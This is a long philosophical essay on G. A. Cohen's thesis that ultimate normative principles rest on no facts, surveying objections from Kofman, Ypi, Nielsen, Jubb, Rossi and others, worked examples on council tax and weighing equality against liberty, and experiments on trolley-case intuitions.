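Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows how a demand for further premises can go on for ever. Achilles presents two premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion, and asks Achilles to add a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion, and asks for a fourth premise, that if the first three are true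 then so is the conclusion. Cohen also asks for a further premise whenever someone supports a principle with a fact, so his demand looks rather like the tortoise's.

According to Kofman, Cohen answered that he was not turning a rule of inference into a premise, and that his questions end after a few steps. This answer is convincing for Anna's promise. A perfectly logical person could accept that people's projects depend on promises and still deny that people should help others pursue their projects. The tortoise, in contrast, refuses to draw a conclusion that its premises imply.

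Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, finds a different regress. She compares Cohen's ultimate principles with Plato's forms, which Plato himself criticised in the *Parmenides*. Suppose all large things are large because of a single form, Largeness. If Largeness is itself large, something must explain why it and the other large things are all large. If nothing explains itself, that explanation can't be Largeness, so there must be a second form of largeness, and by the same reasoning a third. Aristotle called this the "third man" argument, because it applies equally to the form of Man.

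Ypi thinks Cohen makes the assumptions that cause Plato's trouble. Cohen holds that a further principle always explains why a fact supports a principle. He relies on intuition to recognise the ultimate principles, which in her view is much like saying that justice is just. He must also reject self-explanation; otherwise Anna could have ended the questioning at once by saying that people should keep their promises because they should. If Cohen then says that an ultimate principle is valid in itself, he ends the series with the kind of self-explanation he rejected at the start.

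But Cohen asks for an explanation only when someone cites a fact in support of a principle. If Anna cites no fact in support of promoting happiness, he has no basis in his premises for asking her anything more. He doesn't have to say that her last principle explains itself, because it may have no explanation. The comparison with Largeness also fails, because the principle that people should keep their promises does not itself keep promises, so it is not one of the things it explains.

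Ypi is more persuasive when she criticizes Cohen's reasons for expecting the series to end. One reason was that few people believe in infinitely many principles. She points out that the number of principles is a question about moral reality, and Cohen claimed to be neutral on such questions. He could restrict the claim to the principles a particular person holds, which even an expressivist can count, but the restricted claim would no longer support his conclusion about moral truths.

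Ypi also observes that "pain is bad" counts as a fact on Cohen's definition, because he defines a principle as a directive and "pain is bad" does not direct anyone to do anything. Yet it seems to support, on its own, the principle that people should not cause pain. To save his thesis, Cohen would have to add a directive such as "people should not cause what is bad", which hardly anyone who understands the word "bad" needs to be told.

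### When the added principle is empty

Kofman mainly objects that Cohen's thesis is easy to satisfy with additions that explain nothing. Anyone who accepts a principle P because of a fact F is committed to the conditional "if F, then P", and could still believe it after learning that F is false, so the conditional is fact-free. But it doesn't explain why F matters to P.

Anna could add either of two principles to her fact about promises and projects:

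| Added principle | Could Anna still believe it if projects did not depend on promises? | Does it explain why the fact about projects matters? | Does it apply where nobody has promised anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people's projects depend on promises, people should keep their promises | Yes | No | No |
| People should help others to pursue their projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The principle about helping others implies that Anna should move her car if it is blocking a neighbour who has to get to work, whether or not she promised to. Cases without promises can therefore count against the principle. The conditional is only a restatement of the answer she had already given.

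David Miller wanted to exclude empty additions by requiring ultimate principles to be unconditional in form. Kofman replies that the form is not the problem, since "help the needy" and "if someone is needy, you should help them" are logically equivalent. He thinks an added principle explains something only if it is more general than the one it supports, or identifies the features that make an act valuable.

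Kofman argues that this leaves Cohen with a dilemma at the top of the series. Suppose that George ought to visit his mother in hospital. One could add that anyone identical to George and in the same situation ought to visit his mother, but this fact-free principle is useless. It is more helpful to mention how much people in close relationships can affect each other's well-being, because that identifies what matters about George and his mother. Beyond a certain level of generality, however, the principle becomes a platitude that omits these features. Kofman concludes that the last step to a fact-free principle either turns facts already cited into conditions or yields a principle with almost no content.

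Nielsen (2012), in *Rescuing Political Theory from Fact-Insensitivity*, follows one of Cohen's own examples to a platitude. The example is a series of principles that starts with promises and moves through projects and happiness to respect for people. If people deserve respect because they have characteristics that merit respect, the next principle is that everyone ought to respect beings with characteristics that merit respect. Nobody could disagree with this principle, but it does not help anyone find out who deserves respect.

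But the series could have ended differently, with the principle that beings who can plan their own lives deserve respect. This is more than a platitude, because it would apply to any creature with that ability, human or not, and it raises an awkward question about newborn babies, who cannot plan anything. Kofman could answer that a person who gives the ability to plan as the reason for respecting people has already expressed this principle. If so, Cohen's extra step adds no explanation, though it makes the person's commitment explicit enough for others to test.

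Kofman also objects that Cohen states his principles without their exceptions. Each exception ranks one value above another in certain circumstances. Once Anna writes all the exceptions into her principle about promises, the corresponding fact-free conditional has to repeat the whole list, which makes it even harder to see what the repetition explains.

These objections count against Cohen's second premise, that the further principle always *explains* why the fact supports the principle. They don't affect the weaker claim that anyone who bases a principle on a fact is committed to some fact-free principle. But almost everyone can easily accept that claim without changing their views.

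Jubb (2009), in *Logical and epistemic foundationalism about grounding*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two ways a principle can be a ground. It is a *logical* ground if it supplies a premise an argument needs to be valid, and an *epistemic* ground if it gives someone a reason to believe the conclusion. Anna may be surer about promises than about projects, and believe that people should help others with their projects only because this would explain what she already thinks about promises. Her principle about projects then completes the argument without being her reason for accepting its conclusion.

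Jubb grants that Cohen's thesis is true as a matter of logic. But logic can show only that an argument is valid, not that its premises are true, so the thesis can't be used to determine whether anyone's justification is good. Contractualists, who derive moral principles from what people would agree to under suitable conditions, only have to point to a plausible principle that would fill the logical gap. Jubb thinks they can, and that the thesis therefore "lacks critical bite".

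Cohen accepted part of this. Kofman reports that he described the thesis as logical, not epistemic, and compared Anna to someone who knows that a switch turns on the light but has never heard of electricity. She can know that people should keep their promises without knowing the further principle. The comparison is helpful, but it sets a high standard, because electricity is a real explanation that people had to discover and that also accounts for lightning. "People should help others to pursue their projects" is somewhat like that kind of explanation, but "if projects depend on promises, keep your promises" is not like it at all.

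### Facts that make a principle possible

It seems that a principle can require something only if certain facts hold. If the book Anna borrowed has burned, she has no duty to return it, because "ought" implies "can". One might conclude that her ability to return the book is part of what makes returning it her duty, and that no further principle is needed to explain why.

Cohen replied that a fact supports neither of two opposite principles if it permits both equally. If Anna can return the book, it may be true that she ought to, but it may equally be true that she ought not to. Only something other than her ability, such as her promise, can count in favour of one answer. Dancy similarly distinguishes a reason for an act from a condition that merely enables something to be a reason.

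Miller proposed that a broader class of facts can ground principles *presuppositionally*, meaning that some principles make sense only against a certain factual background. For instance, there would be little point in principles for sharing goods if everyone already had as much of everything as they wanted. Cohen can give the same reply here, because scarcity is equally the background to a rule of equal shares and to a rule that the strongest take everything. He held that such circumstances affect whether people can apply principles of justice, but not the content of those principles.

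The reply works for bare preconditions, but some facts about human beings favour one principle over its opposite. Kofman points out that Cohen himself allowed people to give some priority to their own lives, because "we are not nothing but slaves to social justice". Kofman thinks this allowance depends on the fact that people have goals of their own. Angels whose only goal was to serve others would not need it. Since the fact about people's goals counts *for* the allowance, Cohen can't dismiss it as a mere precondition. He has to return to his main argument and say that the fact counts because of a further principle, such as that beings with goals of their own should be free to spend part of their lives on them. That principle could be true even if every being were an angel.

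The principle about beings with their own goals refers to a fact without resting on one. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, calls referring to a fact *internal* fact-sensitivity and resting on one *external* fact-sensitivity. Cohen's thesis concerns only the external kind, which a philosopher can often turn into the internal kind by moving the fact inside the principle. Kofman shows how Rawls could do this. Rawls says that the conditions of human life justify his principles of justice. He could say instead that *if* life is as people know it, they ought to distribute goods according to those principles. The revised principle is fact-free in Cohen's sense, although Rawls would have fitted every detail of it to the facts.

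Internalising facts removes much of the force of Cohen's thesis against philosophers who want principles for the actual world, though it doesn't make the thesis false. The remaining disagreement is about how far to extend moral reasoning beyond that world. Pogge resists extending it to all possible worlds and contexts. Kofman answers that judgements about this world already have implications for others. If hate speech is offensive because people are sensitive to it, then it would not be offensive in a similar world where everyone was indifferent to it. Kofman is right about this case, but a verdict about a world so close to ours gives little help with Cohen's adults who live for twenty-four hours.

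### A web instead of a chain

Nielsen rejects the idea that justification is a series with an end. He argues that a person's principles, factual beliefs and practices form a single web, an idea he takes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. On this view, some principles are fundamental only because they are so deeply embedded in the web that people would give them up last. Justification can move around the web indefinitely and return to where it started, which Nielsen considers harmless if the circle is large enough. He adds that someone with such a web can meet Cohen's requirement that people clearly grasp what their principles are and why they hold them.

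A reader commenting on Mandle's discussion of Cohen's book gave an example of justification in both directions. He could defend his rejection of slavery by appealing to moral equality, or defend moral equality by appealing to his rejection of slavery. The appropriate defence would depend on what the other person already accepted.

Both defences may give someone a reason to believe the conclusion, but Cohen's thesis is about explanation, and explanations of this kind run in only one direction. If slavery is wrong because people are equals, it can't also be true that people are equals because slavery is wrong. A philosopher can therefore be a holist about evidence and still accept Cohen's thesis, as Hurka's defence of reflective equilibrium suggested.

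Nielsen would not accept this compromise. He says that the way beliefs fit together explains them and even makes them intelligible, as well as justifying them. If he is right, nothing in morality has the one-way order that Cohen describes. But this is a claim about the nature of moral truth and needs its own defence. Nielsen's objection also shows that Cohen's thesis is less neutral than Cohen hoped, since the thesis assumes that moral truths, or at least a person's moral convictions, have an order of explanation.

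Nielsen also makes the more modest claim that a principle which seems ultimate today may later turn out to depend on facts. He expects this because it has happened repeatedly in the history of thought. Cohen could agree, since he claims only that some fact-free principle lies behind every principle based on facts, not that people will recognise it when they reach it.

### Can Rawls simply agree?

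If the series can end with a principle of method, as Ronzoni and Valentini propose, Rawls can accept Cohen's thesis. The philosopher Alex Gregory raised a difficulty for views of this kind in a comment below Mandle's post. Even people who think that human beings make principles of justice must think that some ways of making them are better than others. A society whose principles required only the production of enormous quantities of cheese would have made them badly. Either people also made the standard for judging this, in which case the same question arises about that standard, or they did not make it.

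Ronzoni and Valentini reply that the standard need not be a moral one. They imagine several people who have to live together and disagree about how. One favours a hierarchy, another wants a larger share of goods for people with ginger hair, and a third believes in equality. All of them know they cannot prove their own view. If someone proposes that a person called Rex should decide everything, the others will ask why, and nobody can show that Rex knows better than they do. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that imposing any of these views on the others would be irrational, and so that treating people as equals is a requirement of justification itself.

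One objection is that the group could flip a coin, which wouldn't favour anyone's moral beliefs and would settle the matter without the group having to search for principles that everyone can accept. The reply is that the decision to use a coin would itself have to be acceptable to everyone. Since anybody might be right, the argument goes, everybody must take part in constructing a source of authority.

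That step still seems to need a moral principle. Two weather forecasters may each admit that the other could be right, but neither has to find a forecast that both can accept. The members of the imaginary group presumably owe one another more because they are deciding how to treat one another.

Even so, Ronzoni and Valentini are right that Cohen's thesis shows at most that some fact-free principle comes last in a chain of justification. To refute constructivism, he would also have to show that principles about method, combined with any number of facts, can never yield a principle of action. The example of the forecasters gives some reason to doubt that they can yield one, but that argument is separate from his thesis. Ronzoni and Valentini also suspect that the dispute may be partly about which principles to call moral.

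Faik Kurtulmus tried to reconcile Rawls with Cohen in a different way. As Kofman describes his reading, Rawls wants theories of justice to have factual support only because people cannot trust their intuitions about cases that do not arise in this world. Facts would then limit the evidence for a principle but would not make it true, and Cohen would have no objection. Kofman doubts that this was Rawls's main reason, since Rawls also says that without general facts the question of what to choose in the original position would have no definite answer. Kofman adds that people have many intuitions about imaginary worlds and are as certain of them as of any about this one.

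Whichever reading is correct, the argument about facts doesn't settle the rest of Cohen's dispute with Rawls. Jubb separates the thesis from Cohen's claim that principles of justice are not rules for regulating a society, and argues that neither depends on the other. Kofman similarly notes that Cohen also objects to the original position because people there weigh stability and other values along with justice. Rawls could rewrite his principles to rest on no facts, and this objection would remain.

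### What difference it makes

Cohen thought the thesis mattered because it showed that philosophers had left out their ultimate principles. In a passage that Mandle quotes, he says this omission means a "failure to explain why we should adopt the principles that we should adopt". Political realists, who think political philosophy should start from the conditions of real politics and not from morality in general, doubt that stating ultimate principles would help much. Enzo Rossi objects that such principles give too little guidance, and Edward Hall (2013) questions how anyone could decide which of them to endorse.

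Hall argues in *Political realism and fact-sensitivity* that whether people will endorse a political principle depends on their judgements about how it applies to politics, and that those judgements are sensitive to facts. He thinks this discredits theories that begin with non-political examples. His target is Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), which starts with a camping trip where friends share equipment and work, and asks whether a whole society could live by the same principles. Someone may like the principles on the trip but reject them for a country of strangers.

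Andrew Forcehimes and Robert Talisse replied in 2013 that Hall's and Jubb's objections are in danger of refuting themselves. Suppose Hall says that the fact that citizens are strangers counts against sharing everything. Cohen will ask why it counts, and Hall might answer that people should not have to depend on the goodwill of those they have no reason to trust. That is a further principle, and a person could hold it without believing that any country contains strangers. The charge fits Jubb less well, because he grants Cohen's logical claim and attacks only how Cohen uses it. Hall still has a practical point that a verdict on the camping trip is weak evidence for a principle about countries until someone has checked which differences between the trip and a country matter.

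The thesis may also bear on how many basic values there are. Johannsen argues that it supports *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values, none of which accounts for the rest. Cohen was a pluralist himself. In a passage Kofman quotes, he says that people cannot satisfy all their principles all the time, that they have no method for combining them, and that "discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate". His thesis leaves room for pluralism, because the series that begins with promises and the series that begins with pay may end with different principles. But a utilitarian can also accept the thesis and say that every series ends with the principle of utility.

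Bertram and Mandle noticed that the reasoning behind the thesis might count against Cohen's pluralism. Suppose justice favours one policy, welfare favours another, and welfare should take priority in this case. The facts and the two principles together support the welfare policy. If there is always an explanation of why grounds support what they support, something explains why welfare takes priority here. If the explanation is a principle for ranking the two values, that principle would be more fundamental than the principle of justice, which Cohen had placed at the top.

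Cohen can reply that his thesis is about support for principles, whereas this is support for a verdict on one policy. But he based his first premise on the general claim that every ground has such an explanation, and he made no exception for verdicts. He must therefore either admit that some trade-offs have no explanation or say that something other than a principle explains them. Ross could accept this, since he left the final verdict to judgement. It is more dangerous for Cohen, because if something other than a principle can explain why welfare outweighs justice in one case, a particularist will ask why something similar couldn't explain why the fact about people's projects supports keeping promises.

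Another dispute concerns facts about human failings. The political philosopher David Estlund asks whether principles of justice should allow for "bad facts", such as people's selfishness, and argues that a requirement does not lapse merely because people will not bring themselves to meet it. Cohen went further, saying that if equality were impossible because of a greed citizens could not overcome, they would not be to blame, but "their very makeup" would be unjust. If it were impossible for purely organisational reasons, the citizens would not be unjust. Kofman finds this implausible, because beings who could not act justly under even the best institutions would be like lions, and people do not usually accuse lions of injustice to zebras.

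The thesis that ultimate principles are fact-free can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can state their view without relying on any facts. Cohen can say that beings who take more than an equal share out of greed are unjust, whether or not they can help it. Kofman can say that beings are unjust only if they are able to act justly. Neither principle implies that anyone is greedy. People have to consider cases to choose between them. But the choice makes no difference to some of the cases that matter most in practice. The surgeons who demand five times the average wage could presumably work full time for less, so they don't have the excuse that Kofman's lions have.

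## From fact-free principles to verdicts on cases

Even if Cohen is right that people's ultimate principles rest on no facts, they still have to judge particular cases, such as a tax or a surgeon's pay. In *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, Rossi (2015) accepts, unlike many of Cohen's critics, that some fact-free principles are true and substantive. But he argues that nobody can use them to reach a verdict on a real political arrangement, given how Cohen identifies them and handles conflicts between them.

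### Back to intuition

Cohen finds his principles by examining his judgements on particular cases. A principle that fits many of these judgements can overrule a judgement that it doesn't fit, but he says individual judgements keep "a certain sovereignty". He also expects to end up with several ultimate principles that conflict, and he isn't embarrassed that he has no method for trading them off. He suspects that people sometimes demand too much of moral theory in order to reduce their own moral commitment.

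Yet Cohen wanted his principles to bear on practice. He called justice an unachievable ideal that nevertheless governs what people do. He thought the theories of the free-market thinkers Friedman, Hayek and Nozick were crazy as practical proposals but very useful to right-wing politicians, because deep theory gives people strong convictions. Rossi doubts this historical claim, since far-right movements with no interest in theory have done well and parties led by intellectuals have often failed. In any case, he thinks a governing principle must help people see which arrangements are better, as well as inspire them.

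The difficulty comes when a society chooses its rules of regulation, which it adopts for their expected effects. It has to consider what is feasible, and it will usually have to give up some justice for something else, such as efficiency. Bocchiola and Zuolo (2013), in *On justice and other values*, compare Cohen's treatment of such trade-offs with Rawls's and with theories that recognise only one basic value, and conclude that Cohen has no principled way to handle them. So people choosing rules have to consult their intuitions about cases again. Since Cohen's principles came from such intuitions, Rossi asks why anyone should bother to formulate the principles.

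### The broadest backs

Cohen's own example is council tax, which British households pay to their local council. The tax puts each home in a band by value and charges every home in a band the same basic amount. According to Tax Research UK's *There is only one acceptable council tax solution to the care crisis* (2016), a home in the top band, H, is usually charged twice as much as an average home in band D, and a home in the bottom band, A, is charged 67% as much. The charge for a band H home is therefore about three times the charge for a band A home, even if the home is worth fifty times as much. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, says that poor households spend a larger share of their income on the tax than rich ones do. In November 2025 the government announced four higher bands for houses worth over £2 million, but Cheshire (2025), in *Has the Budget improved property taxes?*,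 complains that the tax still relies on the original valuations from 1991.

Cohen says that the bands clearly conflict with the principle that "the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens". Rossi replies that Cohen reaches both the principle and this verdict by intuition, rather than deducing the verdict from the principle. When Cohen answers people who find the bands fair, the two sides argue by bringing up further imaginary cases.

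A commenter on Mandle's post *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* makes such an argument by imagining a tax on beards. Officials would have to draw an arbitrary line between bearded and clean-shaven men, but if the tax was unjust, the line wouldn't be the reason. The commenter thinks tax bands are no more unfair than that line, because any tax has points at which a small difference changes the bill. He suspects that Cohen had another principle in mind, roughly that a tax should not leave someone who started with more money worse off than someone who started with less. If so, people can share Cohen's dislike of the bands without agreeing on which principle they break.

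Rossi somewhat overstates the role of intuition. If the principle means that the owner of a more valuable home must always pay more, the bands clearly break it, because owners at opposite ends of a band pay the same. No intuition is needed to see that, but people do need judgement to decide whether to read the principle so strictly. If a broad back means a high income, a retired nurse with a small pension doesn't have one, even if her house has become valuable. People also have to decide how much a breach matters. Bands save councils the trouble of valuing every home exactly, which may be worth a little unfairness. Like one of Ross's prima facie duties, the principle gives a reason against the bands but doesn't settle whether to abolish them.

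### Where do the weights come from?

Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and everyone agrees on how each scores out of ten for equality and for liberty.

| Policy | Equality | Liberty | Total with weights 0.6 for equality, 0.4 for liberty | Total with weights 0.4 for equality, 0.6 for liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

With the weight of 0.6 on equality, A's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, and A wins. B wins if the weights are reversed, and both policies score 5.5 if the weights are equal. Someone who believes in equality and liberty, and knows all the facts about both policies, still can't choose between them without deciding how much each value matters. The result also depends on the scale. If people scored liberty out of twenty, A would get 6 and B would get 12, and B would win by 7.8 to 7.2 even with the weight of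 0.6 on equality.

The two principles do settle some choices. A policy that scored 4 on equality and 2 on liberty would be worse than both A and B, whatever positive weights anyone used. The principles also let people infer a verdict on one case from a verdict on another. If Anna judges that B is better than A, she must be giving equality less than half the weight. She is then committed to preferring a policy that scores 6 on equality and 5 on liberty to one that scores 9 and 1, because the latter is better only if equality has more than four-sevenths of the weight. She doesn't need a new intuition about this pair, which partly answers Rossi's question about why anyone should formulate principles. But this inference holds only if the weights stay the same from case to case, which Cohen never claimed and many particularists would deny.

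Cohen could also reply that justice is only one value among several, so a principle can identify the more just arrangement even if it doesn't settle which one to choose. *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* discusses his example of people who share the manna that falls from heaven equally because they think that is right. When an extra piece that can't be moved falls on Jane's plot, she destroys it because she thinks it unfair to have more than the others for no good reason. Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person", although he thinks concern for human flourishing can be a good reason to allow such an inequality. His verdict about justice follows from the principle of equality without any weights.

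So Rossi goes too far if he means that we can never use Cohen's principles to identify the more just of two arrangements. But Cohen also says that people must sometimes trade one form of justice off against another, and then even judging which arrangement is more just requires giving weights to those forms. Mandle raises a different doubt by changing the case. He supposes that Jane is completely isolated and can't share the manna or communicate with anyone, but somehow knows that she has received more than other people. Mandle thinks she would be foolish to destroy it. If he is right, the principle of equality does imply a definite verdict on this case, but that verdict is wrong.

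### How close to the ideal?

Describing a perfectly just society and choosing whichever arrangement comes closest doesn't seem to avoid the need for weights. Rossi draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a description of the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two real arrangements. It isn't necessary because, for example, people can see that a tax on the poor alone is worse than a tax on everyone without knowing what the perfect tax would be. It isn't sufficient because an arrangement can resemble the ideal closely and still have little value. If the ideal is a bridge across a river, a ferry is more useful than a bridge that stops nine-tenths of the way across, even though the unfinished bridge resembles the ideal more closely.

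Alternatives can also differ from the ideal in several respects. Suppose the ideal policy would score 10 on both equality and liberty. Policy A falls short by 2 on equality and 7 on liberty, and policy B by 5 and 4. If people add up the shortfalls, A and B are equally far from the ideal, at 9 each. If they go by the largest single shortfall, B is closer, at 5 against 7. They need a reason to prefer one measure to the other, and the ideal doesn't provide it. Rossi allows that Sen may have exaggerated his case against theories of this kind, but thinks an ideal by itself is often a poor guide to judging politics.

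### Fact-free or complete?

Rossi concludes that a political theory can be fact-free or can, at least in principle, settle particular cases, but not both. He doesn't demand "algorithmic precision". He thinks some theories that rest partly on facts settle cases well enough, and cites Alan Thomas's argument that Rawls's theory permits only two kinds of economy, property-owning democracy and liberal market socialism.

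Utilitarianism seems to be a counterexample. A utilitarian can hold, without relying on any fact, that people should produce as much happiness as possible. Once she knows how much happiness policies A and B would produce, she can rank them, and she can rank every other option the same way. She may never find out, but then she lacks information about the policies, whereas Anna had all the information and still lacked weights. Rossi himself mentions that many consequentialist theories (theories that judge acts by their results) give detailed and demanding prescriptions.

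He could reply that fact-free principles have to come from intuitions about cases, as Cohen's do, and that this leads to pluralism. But someone who starts from intuitions may still end up with a single principle, as Sidgwick did when he defended utilitarianism by appealing to axioms he considered self-evident. Bringing in facts doesn't help a pluralist either. Suppose Anna values equality because unequal societies are more violent, and liberty because people need it to plan their lives. Both of her principles now rest on facts, but she still doesn't know how to weigh them against each other. If she decided that liberty always comes first, she could choose B, but she would then have to accept any amount of inequality for a tiny gain in liberty. So the gap arises because she has several principles and no way to rank them, not because the principles are fact-free.

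A single fact-free principle has its own drawback, which Johannsen illustrates with the objection that utilitarianism might require slavery. The usual reply, that slavery would never in fact maximise happiness, doesn't answer someone who thinks that even if slavery did maximise happiness, that would not be a good reason to introduce it. People who defend a principle as fact-free can't dismiss an imaginary case as unrealistic, because they claim to hold the principle whatever the facts are.

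Johannsen guesses that most people who tested their principles this way would find that each one has unacceptable implications in some imaginary case. Each principle would then be either unjustified or not the only ultimate principle. He thinks this favours pluralism, since a pluralist can say that slavery would be efficient in the imagined case but far too unfair.

That defence is almost too easy, because without weights a pluralist can explain away nearly any bad verdict by saying that another principle was more important in that case. Only a case in which happiness seems to count for nothing, such as the crowd's enjoyment of a hanging, would be evidence against including happiness among the ultimate principles. Utilitarianism is easier to refute, because one imaginary case is enough if people trust their judgement about it.

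### When the limits change

Johannsen also argues that pluralists' principles do not contradict each other. He borrows a formula from the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert, who distinguishes principles that guide action from fact-free ones. Action-guiding principles direct certain people to do something in certain circumstances, while fact-free principles direct them to do it "to the extent that they reasonably can", where "can" allows for what is feasible and "reasonably" for the moral drawbacks. People can therefore consistently hold principles of equality and liberty, even if they can't fully satisfy both.

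But the formula doesn't help anyone choose between A and B, because people need weights to decide how much liberty they can reasonably give up for equality. Johannsen admits that the best balance may be hard to find, but sees no reason to doubt in advance that one exists. If it does, that would save pluralism from inconsistency, but it wouldn't provide the guidance that Rossi wants.

A better reply to Rossi is that the facts may change. In another paper, Johannsen reports Gilabert's point that people can alter some limits on what governments can do, such as culture and prevailing political opinion. Reformers who adjusted their deepest principles to fit these limits would no longer have a standard for recognising those limits as obstacles. Cohen had made a similar point about the collapse of the Soviet Union, warning socialists not to conclude that capitalism was more desirable because it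 was more feasible. He argued that people who forget why they valued a goal may fail to pursue it when it becomes feasible.

Johannsen extends the argument to limits that seem permanent. Egalitarians have mostly assumed that governments can't change how natural talents are distributed. Some, including Cohen, think unequal talents are unfair in themselves, while others, including Ronald Dworkin, think they are unfair only if they affect people's access to social goods such as income. As long as governments can redistribute only social goods, this disagreement makes little practical difference. But if genetic technology allowed parents to raise their children's abilities, Cohen's side, unlike Dworkin's, would have a reason to give the least talented priority even if incomes were already fair.

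Rossi could say that people will simply consult their intuitions about genetic technology when it arrives. No doubt they will, but those who have worked out why they object to unequal talents will already know whether the inequality itself needs correcting. They still won't know how much money or parental freedom to give up to correct it.

### Specifying instead of weighing

Richardson (1990), in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems*, proposed that people can resolve some conflicts between principles by making one of the norms more specific, instead of assigning weights. In the case of the retired nurse in the valuable house, the norm that owners of more valuable homes should pay more tax conflicts with the norm that nobody should have to leave home to pay a tax. A council could specify the first norm by adding that owners with low incomes may postpone payment until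 they sell the house or die. The nurse could then stay, and the council would eventually receive the money.

*Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025) explains that Richardson sets conditions on how a specification relates to the original norm, so that people can see how it still respects that norm and is not just a convenient exception. Postponement meets this demand better than a complete exemption would, because the owner of the more valuable home still pays more in the end.

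Once the council has specified the norm, the verdict on the nurse follows from the norm and the facts about her income and house. Paulo (2016) accordingly finds in *Specifying Specification* that Richardson's method, once spelled out, looks much like deduction as legal theorists understand it. But the council also needs a reason to choose this specification over others, such as one that taxes only income. If its only reason is that postponement seems right for the nurse, it is relying on intuition about a case, as Rossi says. It has a better reason if postponement also fits the norms it already accepts about debts and inheritance. Even if the norm began as an intuition about the nurse, it also applies to the next owner in her position, and that owner's case can count against it.

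Specification doesn't always work. If every gain in equality reduces liberty, as in the choice between A and B, it may be impossible to specify either principle in a way that respects both. *Brevi riflessioni* finds the method less effective in such hard cases. Medical ethicists have widely adopted specification because their general principles are too indefinite to apply directly. But Furlan, in *Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification*, considers a challenge like McDowell's, which applies to specified norms as much as to general ones.

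### Bias in facts and in intuitions

Philosophers might accept these gaps in guidance if fact-free principles at least protected them from bias towards existing arrangements. Cohen thought Rawls had introduced this bias by allowing facts about people's present motives into the original position.

Rossi answers that intuitions can favour the status quo too. He argues that morality is itself one of a society's practices, and he cites psychological studies as evidence that people's intuitions are related to the practices they live with. Someone who has always seen surgeons earn five times as much as porters may find the difference fair just because they are used to it. Rossi argues that to deny any such influence, Cohen would have to give up his neutrality about the nature of morality and perhaps claim a special faculty of moral perception, which Cohen had rejected.

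Rossi admits he has not shown that intuitions are as biased as theories that rest on facts. He thinks a full comparison would require a theory of ideology, an account of how social arrangements shape people's beliefs about them. But if people have to weigh their principles by intuition, bias in their intuitions can affect their verdicts even when the principles are free of it. For example, someone may sincerely hold a radical principle of equality but repeatedly give it too little weight to justify changing anyone's pay.

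## Experiments on how people's principles and verdicts affect each other

Like the social practices that worried Rossi, people's principles may shape their verdicts, which is why Rawls in 1951 excluded judgements reached by consciously applying principles. If people pick principles to suit the verdicts they have just given, anything that distorts the verdicts will also distort the principles. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to look for influence in both directions, most of them about imaginary emergencies.

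### Verdicts that fit a principle people can't state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked 332 visitors to a website to rate what people do in 30 short stories, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge, for the same purpose. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there.

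Evan's story differs from each of the others in one main respect, so each comparison tests one principle. There were six pairs of stories for each principle. In all 18 pairs, participants' ratings differed in the direction the principle predicted, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Cushman and colleagues then showed participants pairs they had rated in the predicted way and asked them to explain why. The table shows ratings from the boxcar stories and percentages from the explanations for all six pairs for each principle.

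| Principle | Boxcar stories compared | Average difference in rating | Explanations that could account for the ratings | Explanations that denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by action is worse than harm caused by omission | Evan and Jeff | 0.70 | 81% | 2% |
| Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect | Evan and Dennis | 0.50 | 32% | 17% |
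| Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it | Frank and Evan | 1.07 | 60% | 13% |

To count as satisfactory, an explanation only had to mention some factual difference between the stories that could account for the participant's ratings, whether or not it was the one the experimenters had in mind. Even so, just 32% of the explanations for the intention pairs met this standard. In 22% of the explanations for these pairs, participants said they were unsure how to justify their answers. Others said they must have pressed the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story.

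So people can give verdicts that fit a principle without being able to state it, as Geach would have expected. This supports testing principles by cases. Someone who can't state the principle about means and side effects, even with both stories in view, probably didn't apply it knowingly, so these verdicts come close to what Rawls wanted. Verdicts on actions and omissions are less clearly independent of the corresponding principle, because most participants could state it. But they may have worked it out only when asked, and Cushman and colleagues say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

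Many participants could see that a principle about physical contact explained their verdicts but were unwilling to defend it. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now". The principle therefore fails Rawls's further test that competent judges should accept it on reflection. People who reject the principle have a reason to distrust the verdicts that fit it.

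Verdicts may also fit a moral principle for reasons that have little to do with morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people think about non-moral matters, and that this helps to explain why the distinctions affect moral judgement. If people see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, for example, their harsher verdict on Evan might come from how they think about causes in general, combined with the belief that causing death is bad. In that case, the verdicts would not be good evidence for a separate moral principle about omissions.

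### The order of the cases

If people judge each case on its own facts, the order in which they read the cases shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In their *Push* cases, someone saves five people by pushing one person to his death. In their *Switch* cases, someone saves five by diverting a boxcar onto a track where it kills one. Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Push came first, compared with 54% when Switch came first. The figures were 71% and 55% for other academics, and 68% and 53% for non-academics.

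Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and cases that contrast harming someone with failing to help. The order in which the cases were presented affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

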